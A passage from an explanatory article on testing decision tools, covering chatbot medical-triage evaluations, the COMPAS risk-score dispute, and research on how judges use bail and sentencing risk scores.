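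The objection about follow-up questions is reasonable, and the replication supports it, but real conversations aren't necessarily safer. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) describes an Oxford experiment in which members of the public consulted chatbots about invented illnesses. Only 43% then chose the right next step. Two participants had the same life-threatening scenario. One wrote that it was the worst headache they had ever had, and the chatbot sent them to the emergency room. The other left that phrase out, and the chatbot told them to take aspirin and stay at home. OpenAI replied that the experiment had used an older version of ChatGPT.

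Mount Sinai's researchers said they would test updated versions of ChatGPT Health. Most of the later tests published so far are of other chatbots. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated an emergency too low 23 times and reported high confidence in all 23 cases. They reported high confidence in 96% of all answers, right or wrong. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT rated 9 of 90 cases too low and gave a complete response in 12 of 30 crises.

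Studies of AI triage in ordinary practice are less alarming. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that the tools underrated urgency at rates between 2% and 17%, and found no study that attributed serious harm to the software. However, the studies defined underrating differently, and a patient who stays home on bad advice may never appear in a clinic's records.

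### How to make such a test more informative

A triage test can also have blind spots in its cases, answer format, scale and reference answers. Collecting more answers of the same kind doesn't remove them, just as more records from the same hospitals would not have corrected the pneumonia model.

The most useful change to the test cases would be to include more kinds of emergency, with fewer variants of each. Researchers could also base the cases on real demand for care. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* describes a way to do this using the records of Germany's medical on-call service. The share of emergencies among the cases also affects the score. Six models reached 89% accuracy in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, but half of the 50 cases were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to the emergency room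 would have scored 50% without missing an emergency. Reporting separate error rates for each level of urgency avoids this problem.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend running the same cases in several formats and publishing how often the markers disagree. A scale with a level for "today" would also have separated same-day advice from a two-day wait. Physicians from outside the research team could set the reference answers, each labeling the cases without seeing the others' answers. If they disagreed, as they might over the asthma patient, the test could accept both letters or report the case separately.

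The largest gap is the lack of back-and-forth conversation. *CARE-Bench* (2026), another test of triage advice, points out that a single message can't show whether a system changes its advice as the patient reveals more. *SIM-UT* (2026) uses a second program to play the patient. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) used simulated patients to test a health assistant from the company Verily before its release, and physicians reviewed the results. However, a simulated patient may reveal information more readily than a frightened person would, and may introduce errors.

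Fraile Navarro and colleagues prefer a fixed script that contains the patient's answers to likely questions. In the asthma case, researchers could withhold the lung-function reading until the chatbot asked for it. They could then distinguish a chatbot that never asks from one that gets the reading and still advises waiting.

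## COMPAS and the use of arrests to measure crime

The triage test used doctors' opinions as the correct answers, though other doctors could dispute them. Testing software that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime requires knowing which defendants did. Nobody can observe every crime, so developers and auditors mostly count new arrests instead.

The best-known program of this kind in US courts is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. It uses a defendant's criminal file and interview answers to produce three scores from 1 to 10, for the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. It separately assesses needs such as housing, work and addiction treatment. Risk scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The scores only rank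 the defendant against a comparison group, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of a new offence.

### How a risk score reached a sentencing hearing

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge ordered a background report, which included a COMPAS assessment with high scores on all three of its risk measures.

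The report warned that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, but the prosecutor cited them. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk scores. The two sentences totaled six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis appealed on the grounds that the program was secret, judged him by the behaviour of a group, and took his sex into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected the appeal in July 2016. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) wrote for the court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could have corrected any errors in the 21 questions and answers it listed about his history. The trial judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

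Under the ruling, judges may consider a COMPAS score when they look for low-risk offenders to keep out of prison, assess whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, or set the terms of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate because a judge who finds that an offender can't be supervised safely has few options besides prison.

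Any background report that contains a COMPAS score must now carry five warnings:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
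- The comparison group is a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a test on Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

None of the five warnings to judges includes the fact that researchers check these scores against arrests. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. The court had also turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief.

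### ProPublica's audit

The third warning drew on an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, published less than two months earlier. Florida has strong open-records laws, so reporters could obtain thousands of people's scores and look up what happened to them afterwards.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters matched COMPAS scores to criminal records. The sheriff of Broward County supplied the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and the reporters kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the court clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They checked 400 random cases and found errors in 3.75%.

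The reporters counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, leaving out traffic tickets, some breaches of local ordinances and arrests for missing a court date. They treated a medium or high score as a flag for risk of reoffending. The main comparison covers 7,214 people, most of them Black or white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
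| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those not rearrested (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those rearrested (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely to have been flagged. Northpointe answered with the figures in the last row, which show that flagged defendants of both races were rearrested at similar rates, so a flag meant much the same for either race. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed this on ProPublica's data and found that individual scores were also roughly calibrated by race. COMPAS ranked defendants about equally well within each race, though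 not very well for either. It put two random defendants in the right order about 62% of the time.

### Why both sides had their figures right

Chouldechova showed that the two findings are connected by an identity:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the group's rearrest rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who are rearrested, and FNR is the false negative rate.

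The formula follows from counting. In a group of *N* people, police rearrest *pN*, and the tool has correctly flagged a share 1 − FNR of them. There are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for each correct one, so multiplying the number of correct flags by that ratio gives the number of false flags. Dividing that number by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who were not rearrested gives the false positive rate, and *N* cancels.

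In each of two invented groups of 1,200 people, the positive predictive value (PPV) is 0.6 and the false negative rate (FNR) is 0.35, but police rearrest 50% of the first group and 40% of the second.

| | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 600 | 480 |
| Rearrested and flagged (65%) | 390 | 312 |
| All flagged (so that 60% are rearrested) | 650 | 520 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 260 | 208 |
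| Not rearrested | 600 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 260/600 = 43% | 208/720 = 29% |

The tool's results are identical for the groups on two measures and very different on the third. The first group has more correct flags and therefore more false ones. It also has fewer people without a new arrest, so a larger share of them are falsely flagged. As long as the tool makes some false flags and the groups' rearrest rates differ, no adjustment can equalise all three measures.

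A designer can choose which measure to leave unequal. Chouldechova calculated the effect in Broward of lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to that of white defendants while also making PPV equal for both groups. COMPAS would have missed about 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested, instead of 28%. Using a different threshold for each race could balance the error rates much better if PPV were allowed to differ slightly. The choice depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to detention, a false flag takes away someone's freedom, whereas a flag that brings help with housing or addiction may do little harm.

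The identity doesn't show that the whole gap was a harmless result of arithmetic. Among defendants without a new arrest, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The odds were still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge.

The audit also found that COMPAS was miscalibrated by sex, a result that got less attention. Of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk, 47.5% were rearrested within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. A judge who saw the same rating for a man and a woman would have overestimated the woman's risk. Northpointe offered a version for women, but Broward County did not use it. The difference in rearrest rates weighs against Loomis's objection to the use of sex, because a tool that ignores sex can be less accurate for both sexes.

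### What public records could show and what secrecy hid

ProPublica didn't need Northpointe's cooperation to compare scores with arrests, and it published its data, so others could check the audit. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica had built the two-year data. The reporters applied the two-year cut-off correctly to people without a new arrest but not to people with one, so they kept too many people who had been rearrested. This inflated the rearrest rates and the share of flagged people who were rearrested. It didn't affect the false positive rate, which is calculated only among people who weren't rearrested.

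The records did not contain the formula. ProPublica reported that Northpointe had disclosed some of the factors, including education and employment, but not the calculations. Outsiders weren't sure how many inputs there were. ProPublica described 137 questions, and some researchers assumed that all of them were used to calculate the risk score. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that most of the 137 measure needs and are not used to predict risk.

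Without the formula, nobody outside the company could settle which explanation of the racial gap in scores was right. ProPublica had found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with the same age group, sex, criminal history and later arrests. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* reports an attempt to reconstruct parts of the formula from public data. It concludes instead that the score depends on age in a more complicated way than people had assumed, and that once this is taken into account, the score need not depend on race.

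The same study suggests that COMPAS scores may often be miscalculated. A person reading a score can't tell whether it is based on a typing error. Loomis could check the 21 answers in the report, but not what the program did with them. The defence's expert witness pointed out that the court didn't know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

It is unclear how much accuracy would be lost by replacing COMPAS, which is secret, with a published model. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model that used only four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. Publishing such a model in full would let defendants find errors in their own scores. But it would still predict arrests rather than crime, because researchers would have fitted and tested it on arrest data.

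### When arrests differ from crimes

Every quantity in Chouldechova's identity depends on who was rearrested. In Broward, the rearrest rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, a ratio of 1.3. That gap could reflect a real difference in offending, but the audit's tables would be the same if both groups reoffended equally often and police caught Black reoffenders 1.3 times as often as white ones.

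Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, measured how much the chance of arrest varies. They used data on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. Police made an arrest in 54% of simple assault incidents in and around Nashville, compared with 26% in Memphis, in the same state.

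Suppose that in each city 1,000 people leave jail and 300 of them go on to commit one simple assault each (these numbers are invented). At the recorded rates, police rearrest 162 people in Nashville and 78 in Memphis. A score that predicts a risk of 16% in Nashville and 8% in Memphis matches the arrests almost exactly, so it passes any test of calibration against them. But the true rate is 30% in both cities, so the score is too low in both and makes people in Nashville look twice as dangerous as people in Memphis when they are equally dangerous.

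COMPAS could not have detected this error itself, because its data show "no new arrest" both for someone who reoffends without being caught and for someone who commits no crime. Arrests also affect the inputs. Loomis's report listed 12 earlier arrests. Where police arrest people readily, defendants have longer records and more rearrests, and the score appears to work well partly because both depend on the same police.

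### How far arrests misstate offending

Most violent crimes never lead to an arrest. Fogliato and colleagues cite a survey estimate that victims reported about two in five violent crimes to police in 2019. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015 in which police cleared 46% of the violent crimes and 19% of the property crimes they knew of. The missing arrests would matter less for comparisons between groups if they were spread evenly across those groups.

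Arrests are not a reliable measure of drug and traffic offences. Police find many of these offences by choosing whom to stop and search, and Fogliato and colleagues describe ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for them.

Some criminologists consider arrests a measure of violent crime with almost no racial bias. Police have less discretion about whether to arrest someone for a serious assault than for drug possession, and victims' descriptions of offenders provide a check that doesn't depend on arrests. Beck's *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (2021), from the Bureau of Justice Statistics, reports that Black people made up 33% of those arrested for nonfatal violent crimes in 2018. In the bureau's survey of victims, as quoted by Law Officer, they made up 29% of violent offenders. The two figures are fairly close, and both are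 well above Black people's 13% share of the population.

Fogliato and colleagues' data even show police arresting white offenders more often:

| Share of recorded incidents that led to arrest | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

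Much of the difference comes from where the crimes happen. In Memphis, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But the city's overall arrest rate was low, and it accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Some police agencies also might not report incidents that end without an arrest, which may contribute to the difference.

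On this evidence, arrests for violent crime do not greatly exaggerate the overall share committed by Black people, but they are still a poor measure of which individuals are dangerous. Police made an arrest in about a quarter of recorded rapes and more than half of aggravated assaults by white offenders, so a tool trained on arrests for any violent crime will tend to underestimate the risk from sex offenders. A tool used in both Memphis and Nashville will underestimate the risk in Memphis.

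The argument about violent crime also doesn't cover most of the ProPublica dispute, which concerned arrests for any new misdemeanor or felony. In one of ProPublica's samples, 2,809 of 6,172 defendants were arrested again within two years, while in its sample for violent crime, 652 of 4,020 were arrested for a new violent offence. Many of the arrests behind the main figures must therefore have been for nonviolent offences, where the evidence of uneven policing is stronger.

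*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) calculates how unequal the chance of arrest would have to be between races to overturn a finding about fairness. In an example using a sentencing commission's data, a small gap in that chance could explain all of the apparent miscalibration. For the Broward data, the same method shows that racial disparities measured against actual offending could be larger than those measured against arrests, even if both groups offended equally often. These results only limit the range of possible values, and arrest records alone can't show where in that range the true values lie.

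### Defendants whose outcomes stay hidden

An arrest record can be wrong about whether someone who was free committed a crime. It also can't show what someone jailed before trial would have done if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to illustrate this second problem, known as selective labels.

Figures in *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) show how visible outcomes can mislead. Judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 15% of these failed to appear in court. They set bail for the other 31%, and 9% of these failed to appear. The second group looks safer because only 45% of them ever got out of jail. The study's overall rate of 13% implies that the 9% is a share of everyone with bail set, including those who stayed in jail. Among those who got out, about 20% failed to appear.

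The remaining 17% of all defendants stayed in jail. If judges had released them too and all had appeared, the overall rate of failure to appear would have been 13%. If none had appeared, it would have been about 30%. The records are compatible with any rate between those two.

The problem also affects the COMPAS audit. This is because ProPublica could follow people only while they were out of jail, and Broward County used the scores when deciding whom to release. If judges kept many high scorers in jail, the high scorers they released may have seemed safer for other reasons. The rearrest rates of 63% and 59% would then be too low for flagged defendants as a whole. Nobody can calculate the size of this effect from the outcomes of those released.

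Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, tested how much the missing outcomes matter when training a model. They used 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases from 2016 to 2020 to predict who would fail to appear, and compared five ways of treating defendants whose detention had determined the outcome. Of the defendants whom judges had denied bail, only 0.01% failed to appear, mostly because of rare events such as escape or death.

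| Treatment of detained defendants | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Keep the recorded outcome, usually "appeared" | They would also have appeared if released |
| Change the outcome to "failed to appear" | None would have appeared if released |
| Leave them out | Judges detained people more or less at random |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to released defendants who resemble them | The data include everything that influenced the judge |
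| Fill in the outcome from the most similar released defendants | People with similar records behave similarly |

The first treatment repeats the mistake of the pneumonia models. Judges detain the people they consider risky, detention makes those people appear in court, and the model learns to rate similar people as reliable. The model can't account for detention because it isn't among the inputs. The researchers had to leave it out, since a judge who wants advice on bail hasn't yet decided whether to detain the defendant.

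Steging and Zbiegień trained three types of model with each treatment. The choice of treatment changed the predictions more than the choice of model did. Giving extra weight to some released defendants produced almost the same results as leaving out the detained ones. All the models were weak even on released defendants, scoring about 10 to 11 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Better accuracy on released defendants wouldn't show which treatment was right for detained defendants.

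They suggest that the first two treatments could serve as lower and upper limits. A court could see how much a defendant's score changes between them, and a wide range would indicate that the score depends on an assumption. The range would be more informative than a single number, though it would not reveal the missing outcome. Defendants would also find it hard to challenge a filled-in outcome, since they can't prove what they would have done if a judge had released them.

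### Risk tools in 2025 and 2026

The missing outcomes matter more as courts rely on risk tools for bail. Steging and Zbiegień report that a growing number of US states are replacing cash bail, which keeps poorer defendants in jail, with risk assessments. Like COMPAS, these assessments weigh a defendant's criminal history and other personal characteristics. Steging and Zbiegień also cite a 2025 study in Britain that used a national database of convicted offenders to predict general and violent reoffending and reported high accuracy.

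Researchers have also begun to apply language models to bail. Steging and Zbiegień cite two Indian projects from 2025. One uses language models trained further for the task, and the other lets a large language model look up relevant documents before it predicts the outcome of a bail application. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the court's ruling, which is easier to observe than a crime. But a model that predicts every ruling correctly also reproduces the judges' mistakes, and its accuracy doesn't show whether the people they jailed would have come back to court.

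## How judges use risk scores in Virginia and Dane County

American judges who see a risk score usually still make the decision, and their power to overrule the score is meant to protect defendants from its mistakes. Overruling a score can correct a blind spot only when the judge does it because of relevant information the score leaves out, such as signs of mental illness on the night of the arrest. A judge may also overrule a score because he or she misjudges the risk, or accepts the estimate but cares about something else, such as how much blame a 19-year-old deserves.

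### The case for relying on scores

The strongest evidence in favour of scores comes from bail decisions in New York City. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) estimates that if a machine-learning model chose whom to jail before trial, the city could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

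The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest of the working paper, explains that the 24.7% loosely described as "crime" refers to failures to appear in court, and that other offences would fall by 11.1%. The researchers used over 500,000 cases from 2008 to 2013 and gave the model only case information that judges also had. Judges released about half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%.

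Since nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, the researchers used differences between judges. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so a lenient judge and a strict one see similar defendants. Suppose each handles 100 cases (these figures are invented). The lenient judge releases 90 people, of whom 18 miss their court date, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 do. The model picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 for jail. All ten were actually released, so their outcomes are on record. If seven of them missed court, the model would have released 80 people, of whom 11 missed court, compared with the strict judge's 15.

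This comparison can't show what would happen to people whom even the lenient judge jailed. The two headline estimates come from re-ranking all defendants, so they also depend on assumptions about those people.

A judge who departs from the model hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The UChicago Crime Lab (2024) counts a release decision as a systematic prediction mistake only if it results from misjudging the risk of a group of defendants, given their recorded characteristics, and not from the judge's preferences about who should face bail. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a statistical test for such mistakes. Applied to 758,027 New York decisions, it found them in at least 20% of judges, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. (The article adds that algorithms would therefore be 20% more accurate, but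 the figure is a share of judges, not a gain in accuracy.)

### Sentencing in Virginia

The New York estimates assume that the model's choices take effect, but judges in Virginia could ignore the risk scores they were given. The state abolished parole in 1994, and according to *Assessing Risk*, legislators wanted a risk tool that would keep some nonviolent offenders out of prison, to offset longer stays for violent ones. Courts began using risk scores for nonviolent felonies and sex offences in the early 2000s. Nonviolent offenders with low scores were recommended for alternatives to jail or prison, while a high score raised the upper end of a sex offender's recommended sentence. *Judging Risk* reports that in 2016, 46% of the nonviolent offenders who qualified for the assessment scored as low risk.

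Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders whose scores fell just below the cut-off, and who were therefore recommended for an alternative sentence, with those just above it. The two groups are nearly alike, so a difference in their sentences is probably due to the recommendation. Nonviolent offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges clearly paid attention to the scores, but they followed fewer than half of the recommendations for an alternative sentence.

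Stevenson and Doleac then estimated the effect of the whole policy by comparing how outcomes changed for offenders who were eligible for the assessment and for those who were not. Among nonviolent offenders, the overall rate of incarceration stayed the same, because added time for people with high scores offset reduced time for people with low scores. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges identify the dangerous offenders. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

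Part of the explanation is how judges treated young defendants. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending and counts heavily in the score, so people under 23 tend to score high. Stevenson and Doleac estimated how the policy changed judges' treatment of young defendants relative to older ones, and simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations.

| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | Judges free to overrule | Recommendations always followed |
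|---|---|---|
| Probability of incarceration | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

Courts have long treated young people more leniently because they consider them less to blame. These overrides reflected that aim and did not correct a blind spot, since the score correctly rated young defendants as more likely to reoffend. In Stevenson and Doleac (2024), the published version of the study, strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

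They also considered other explanations. Prison might make high-risk offenders more likely to commit crimes later, but in these data incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. The score may also have been a weak predictor. Even the researchers' own model explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, although both it and the score could sort many defendants by risk.

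The study found no statewide effect of the scores on racial disparities in sentencing, though it could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. In the courts that responded most to the scores, the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences grew. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

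### Why bail is different from sentencing

A judge deciding a sentence may weigh blame, deterrence and the seriousness of the crime as well as the risk of reoffending. At bail, the judge mainly considers whether the defendant will return to court and stay out of trouble until trial. If overriding a risk score at bail leads to more missed court dates, that is fairly good evidence of a mistake. More reoffending after a lenient sentence is weaker evidence, because the judge may have accepted that risk for another reason.

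Stevenson and Doleac expect that judges dislike jailing teenagers at bail hearings too. If so, the New York simulation may have counted some deliberate leniency as error.

### The Dane County trial

Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a bail score, the Public Safety Assessment, in a randomised trial. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrest cases, about 40% of those enrolled, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). They describe the results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings. Imai and colleagues analysed an earlier version of the same data in 2023.

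The score uses nine factors about criminal history and age, but not race or sex. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime on six levels each, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which means release without a deposit. Judges saw the assessment only in randomly chosen cases, but the researchers knew the recommendation in every case.

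| Recommendation and decision | Judge did not see the score (943 cases) | Judge saw the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Score: cash bail; judge: signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Score: signature bond; judge: cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Showing the judge the score reduced disagreement with the formula from 30% of cases to about 24%. The judge still set cash bail in roughly a quarter of cases with or without the score, whereas following the formula would have meant cash bail in more than a third.

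### How the trial handles unseen outcomes

A judge can err by releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or by setting cash bail for someone who would have caused no trouble. The second error can't be observed because of selective labels. Random assignment still makes it possible to compare the judge's errors with and without the score, because both groups should contain about the same number of people who would cause no trouble if released. That number, *n*, is unknown. The other figures here are invented.

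| Per 1,000 cases | Without the score | With the score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, no trouble | 600 | 610 | +10 |
| Released, trouble (error) | 150 | 130 | −20 |
| Unnecessary cash bail (error) | *n* − 600 | *n* − 610 | −10 |
| All errors | *n* − 450 | *n* − 480 | −30 |

Nobody can say how many errors there were in either column, but the second column has 30 fewer whatever *n* is. This comparison is valid only if showing the judge the score affects defendants solely through the judge's decision. It would fail if the judge told defendants their scores and this changed their behaviour.

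In the real data, the score made no statistically significant difference to either kind of error or to total errors, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime. Seeing the score also did not clearly improve the judge's record when overruling it.

Evaluating the score on its own is harder, because no group of defendants had their bail set by formula. The researchers calculated the range within which the answer must lie. When the judge's decision matches the formula's recommendation, both produce the same errors, so only the cases where they differ affect the comparison. Among the 943 cases without the score, the judge released 195 people for whom the formula recommended cash bail, and their outcomes are known. In another 89 cases, the judge set cash bail where the formula recommended release, so no one knows what would have happened if the person had been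 released.

Suppose that police arrested ten of the 195 for a new violent crime, which is close to the 5% rate in the whole sample. The formula was then wrong about 185 of them and the judge about ten. The outcomes in the other 89 cases are missing, but the judge makes fewer errors overall whatever they are. If none of those 89 people would have committed a violent crime, the formula makes 185 errors and the judge 99. If all of them would have, the formula makes 274 and the judge ten.

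Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined version of this calculation, which also draws on the group where the judge saw the score. They found that the formula alone would have imposed significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. Its total error rate for violent crime was also significantly higher. They gave the same facts about each defendant to Llama 3, an open language model, which was also harsher than the judge.

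These results depend heavily on the formula's threshold for cash bail. If 5% of people commit a violent crime and both kinds of error count equally, releasing everyone is wrong only 5% of the time, and any stricter rule is likely to do worse. A score could rank defendants well and still do worse in this comparison because its threshold is too low. The researchers partly addressed this by varying how much each error counted relative to the other. For missed court dates, the judge did better than the score if one unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as one wrongful release. At lower ratios the result was unclear, and the score was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

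They also looked for cases where showing the score would help. The best rule they found was to show it only for defendants with fairly high risk levels and a flag for violence, which would have lowered the error rate by about one percentage point.

### Which judges improve on the score

A fairer test of a judge's predictions keeps the number of releases the same. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) ran this test on 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. By law, these judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime before trial. They overruled 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of its recommendations to detain one.

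For a judge who released 85% of defendants, the researchers asked how many of the 85% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again. Because the release rates are equal, being stricter or more lenient than the algorithm's designers doesn't affect how a judge compares with the algorithm. A judge can do better or worse only by ranking defendants differently.

The algorithm would have released some people who were in jail, so the researchers again relied on the near-random assignment of cases. They plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who got into trouble, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimate of how many people below a particular score, including those in jail, would get into trouble if all of them were released.

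About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, though that figure has a standard error of 14 percentage points. The other 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2025 with the same main finding.

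The comparison with random choice depends on a small difference. Of the people whom judges released, 15.9% got into trouble, compared with an estimated 14.7% if judges had released everyone. These figures suggest that the people judges jailed would have been less likely to get into trouble than those they released, but the second figure has a standard error of one percentage point, so the opposite could also be true. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more certain. The share was at least 87% when the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that point.

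Rearrests are also an imperfect measure of crime, as the COMPAS dispute showed. A judge who gave less weight to arrests in a heavily policed neighbourhood might predict crime correctly and still look wrong in these data. This problem probably doesn't explain the main result, because the researchers found a similar result when they counted only missed court dates, which depend less on where police patrol.

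### Useful information and noise

The successful judges overruled the algorithm at least as often as the others, and for people with similar scores and records. To find out how they differed, Angelova and colleagues built a second model that predicted judges' release decisions using only the facts available to the original algorithm. The successful judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, so something outside those facts was helping them. The other judges' decisions were worse than the predicted ones, which suggests that the extra information was adding errors.

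Much of this information was in the report that judges read before the hearing, which might include that a defendant was homeless, showed signs of mental illness or posed a threat to a witness. In a survey, the successful judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the others gave more weight to characteristics such as race. The less successful judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the warnings in the report.

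Events unrelated to the defendant also influenced the less successful judges. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), these judges released fewer of their other defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The largest drop in their release rate was about 12 percentage points. The successful judges showed no such reaction.

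A court can't easily tell in advance whose overrides to trust. Judges' experience, politics, race and sex did not predict whether their overrides were successful, though former police officers were less likely to succeed. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which extra facts are useful, such as whether a defendant can afford bail. Some of those facts could also go into the score, since officials already record them.

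### Pressure on judges to follow a score

Dyevre's review *Man and Machine* (2026) finds that risk assessment tools have had at most modest effects on judges' bail and sentencing decisions. When the tools do affect a decision, it may not be because the judge has learned anything about the risk.

Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studies a period when bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that the recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. Stevenson and Doleac suggest something similar for Virginia, where sex offenders' sentences fell overall even though the policy could only recommend longer ones. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime may face public anger, and a low score offers some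 protection.

Judges may also interpret the same information differently depending on the defendant. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about invented defendants, with or without a risk estimate. The estimate lowered the probability of incarceration for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4%, and raised it for poor defendants from 45.8% to 61.2%.

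Public scrutiny doesn't seem to make judges use scores better. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before an election, bail judges who were up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and the rate of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed.

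## The Minab school strike and AI-assisted targeting

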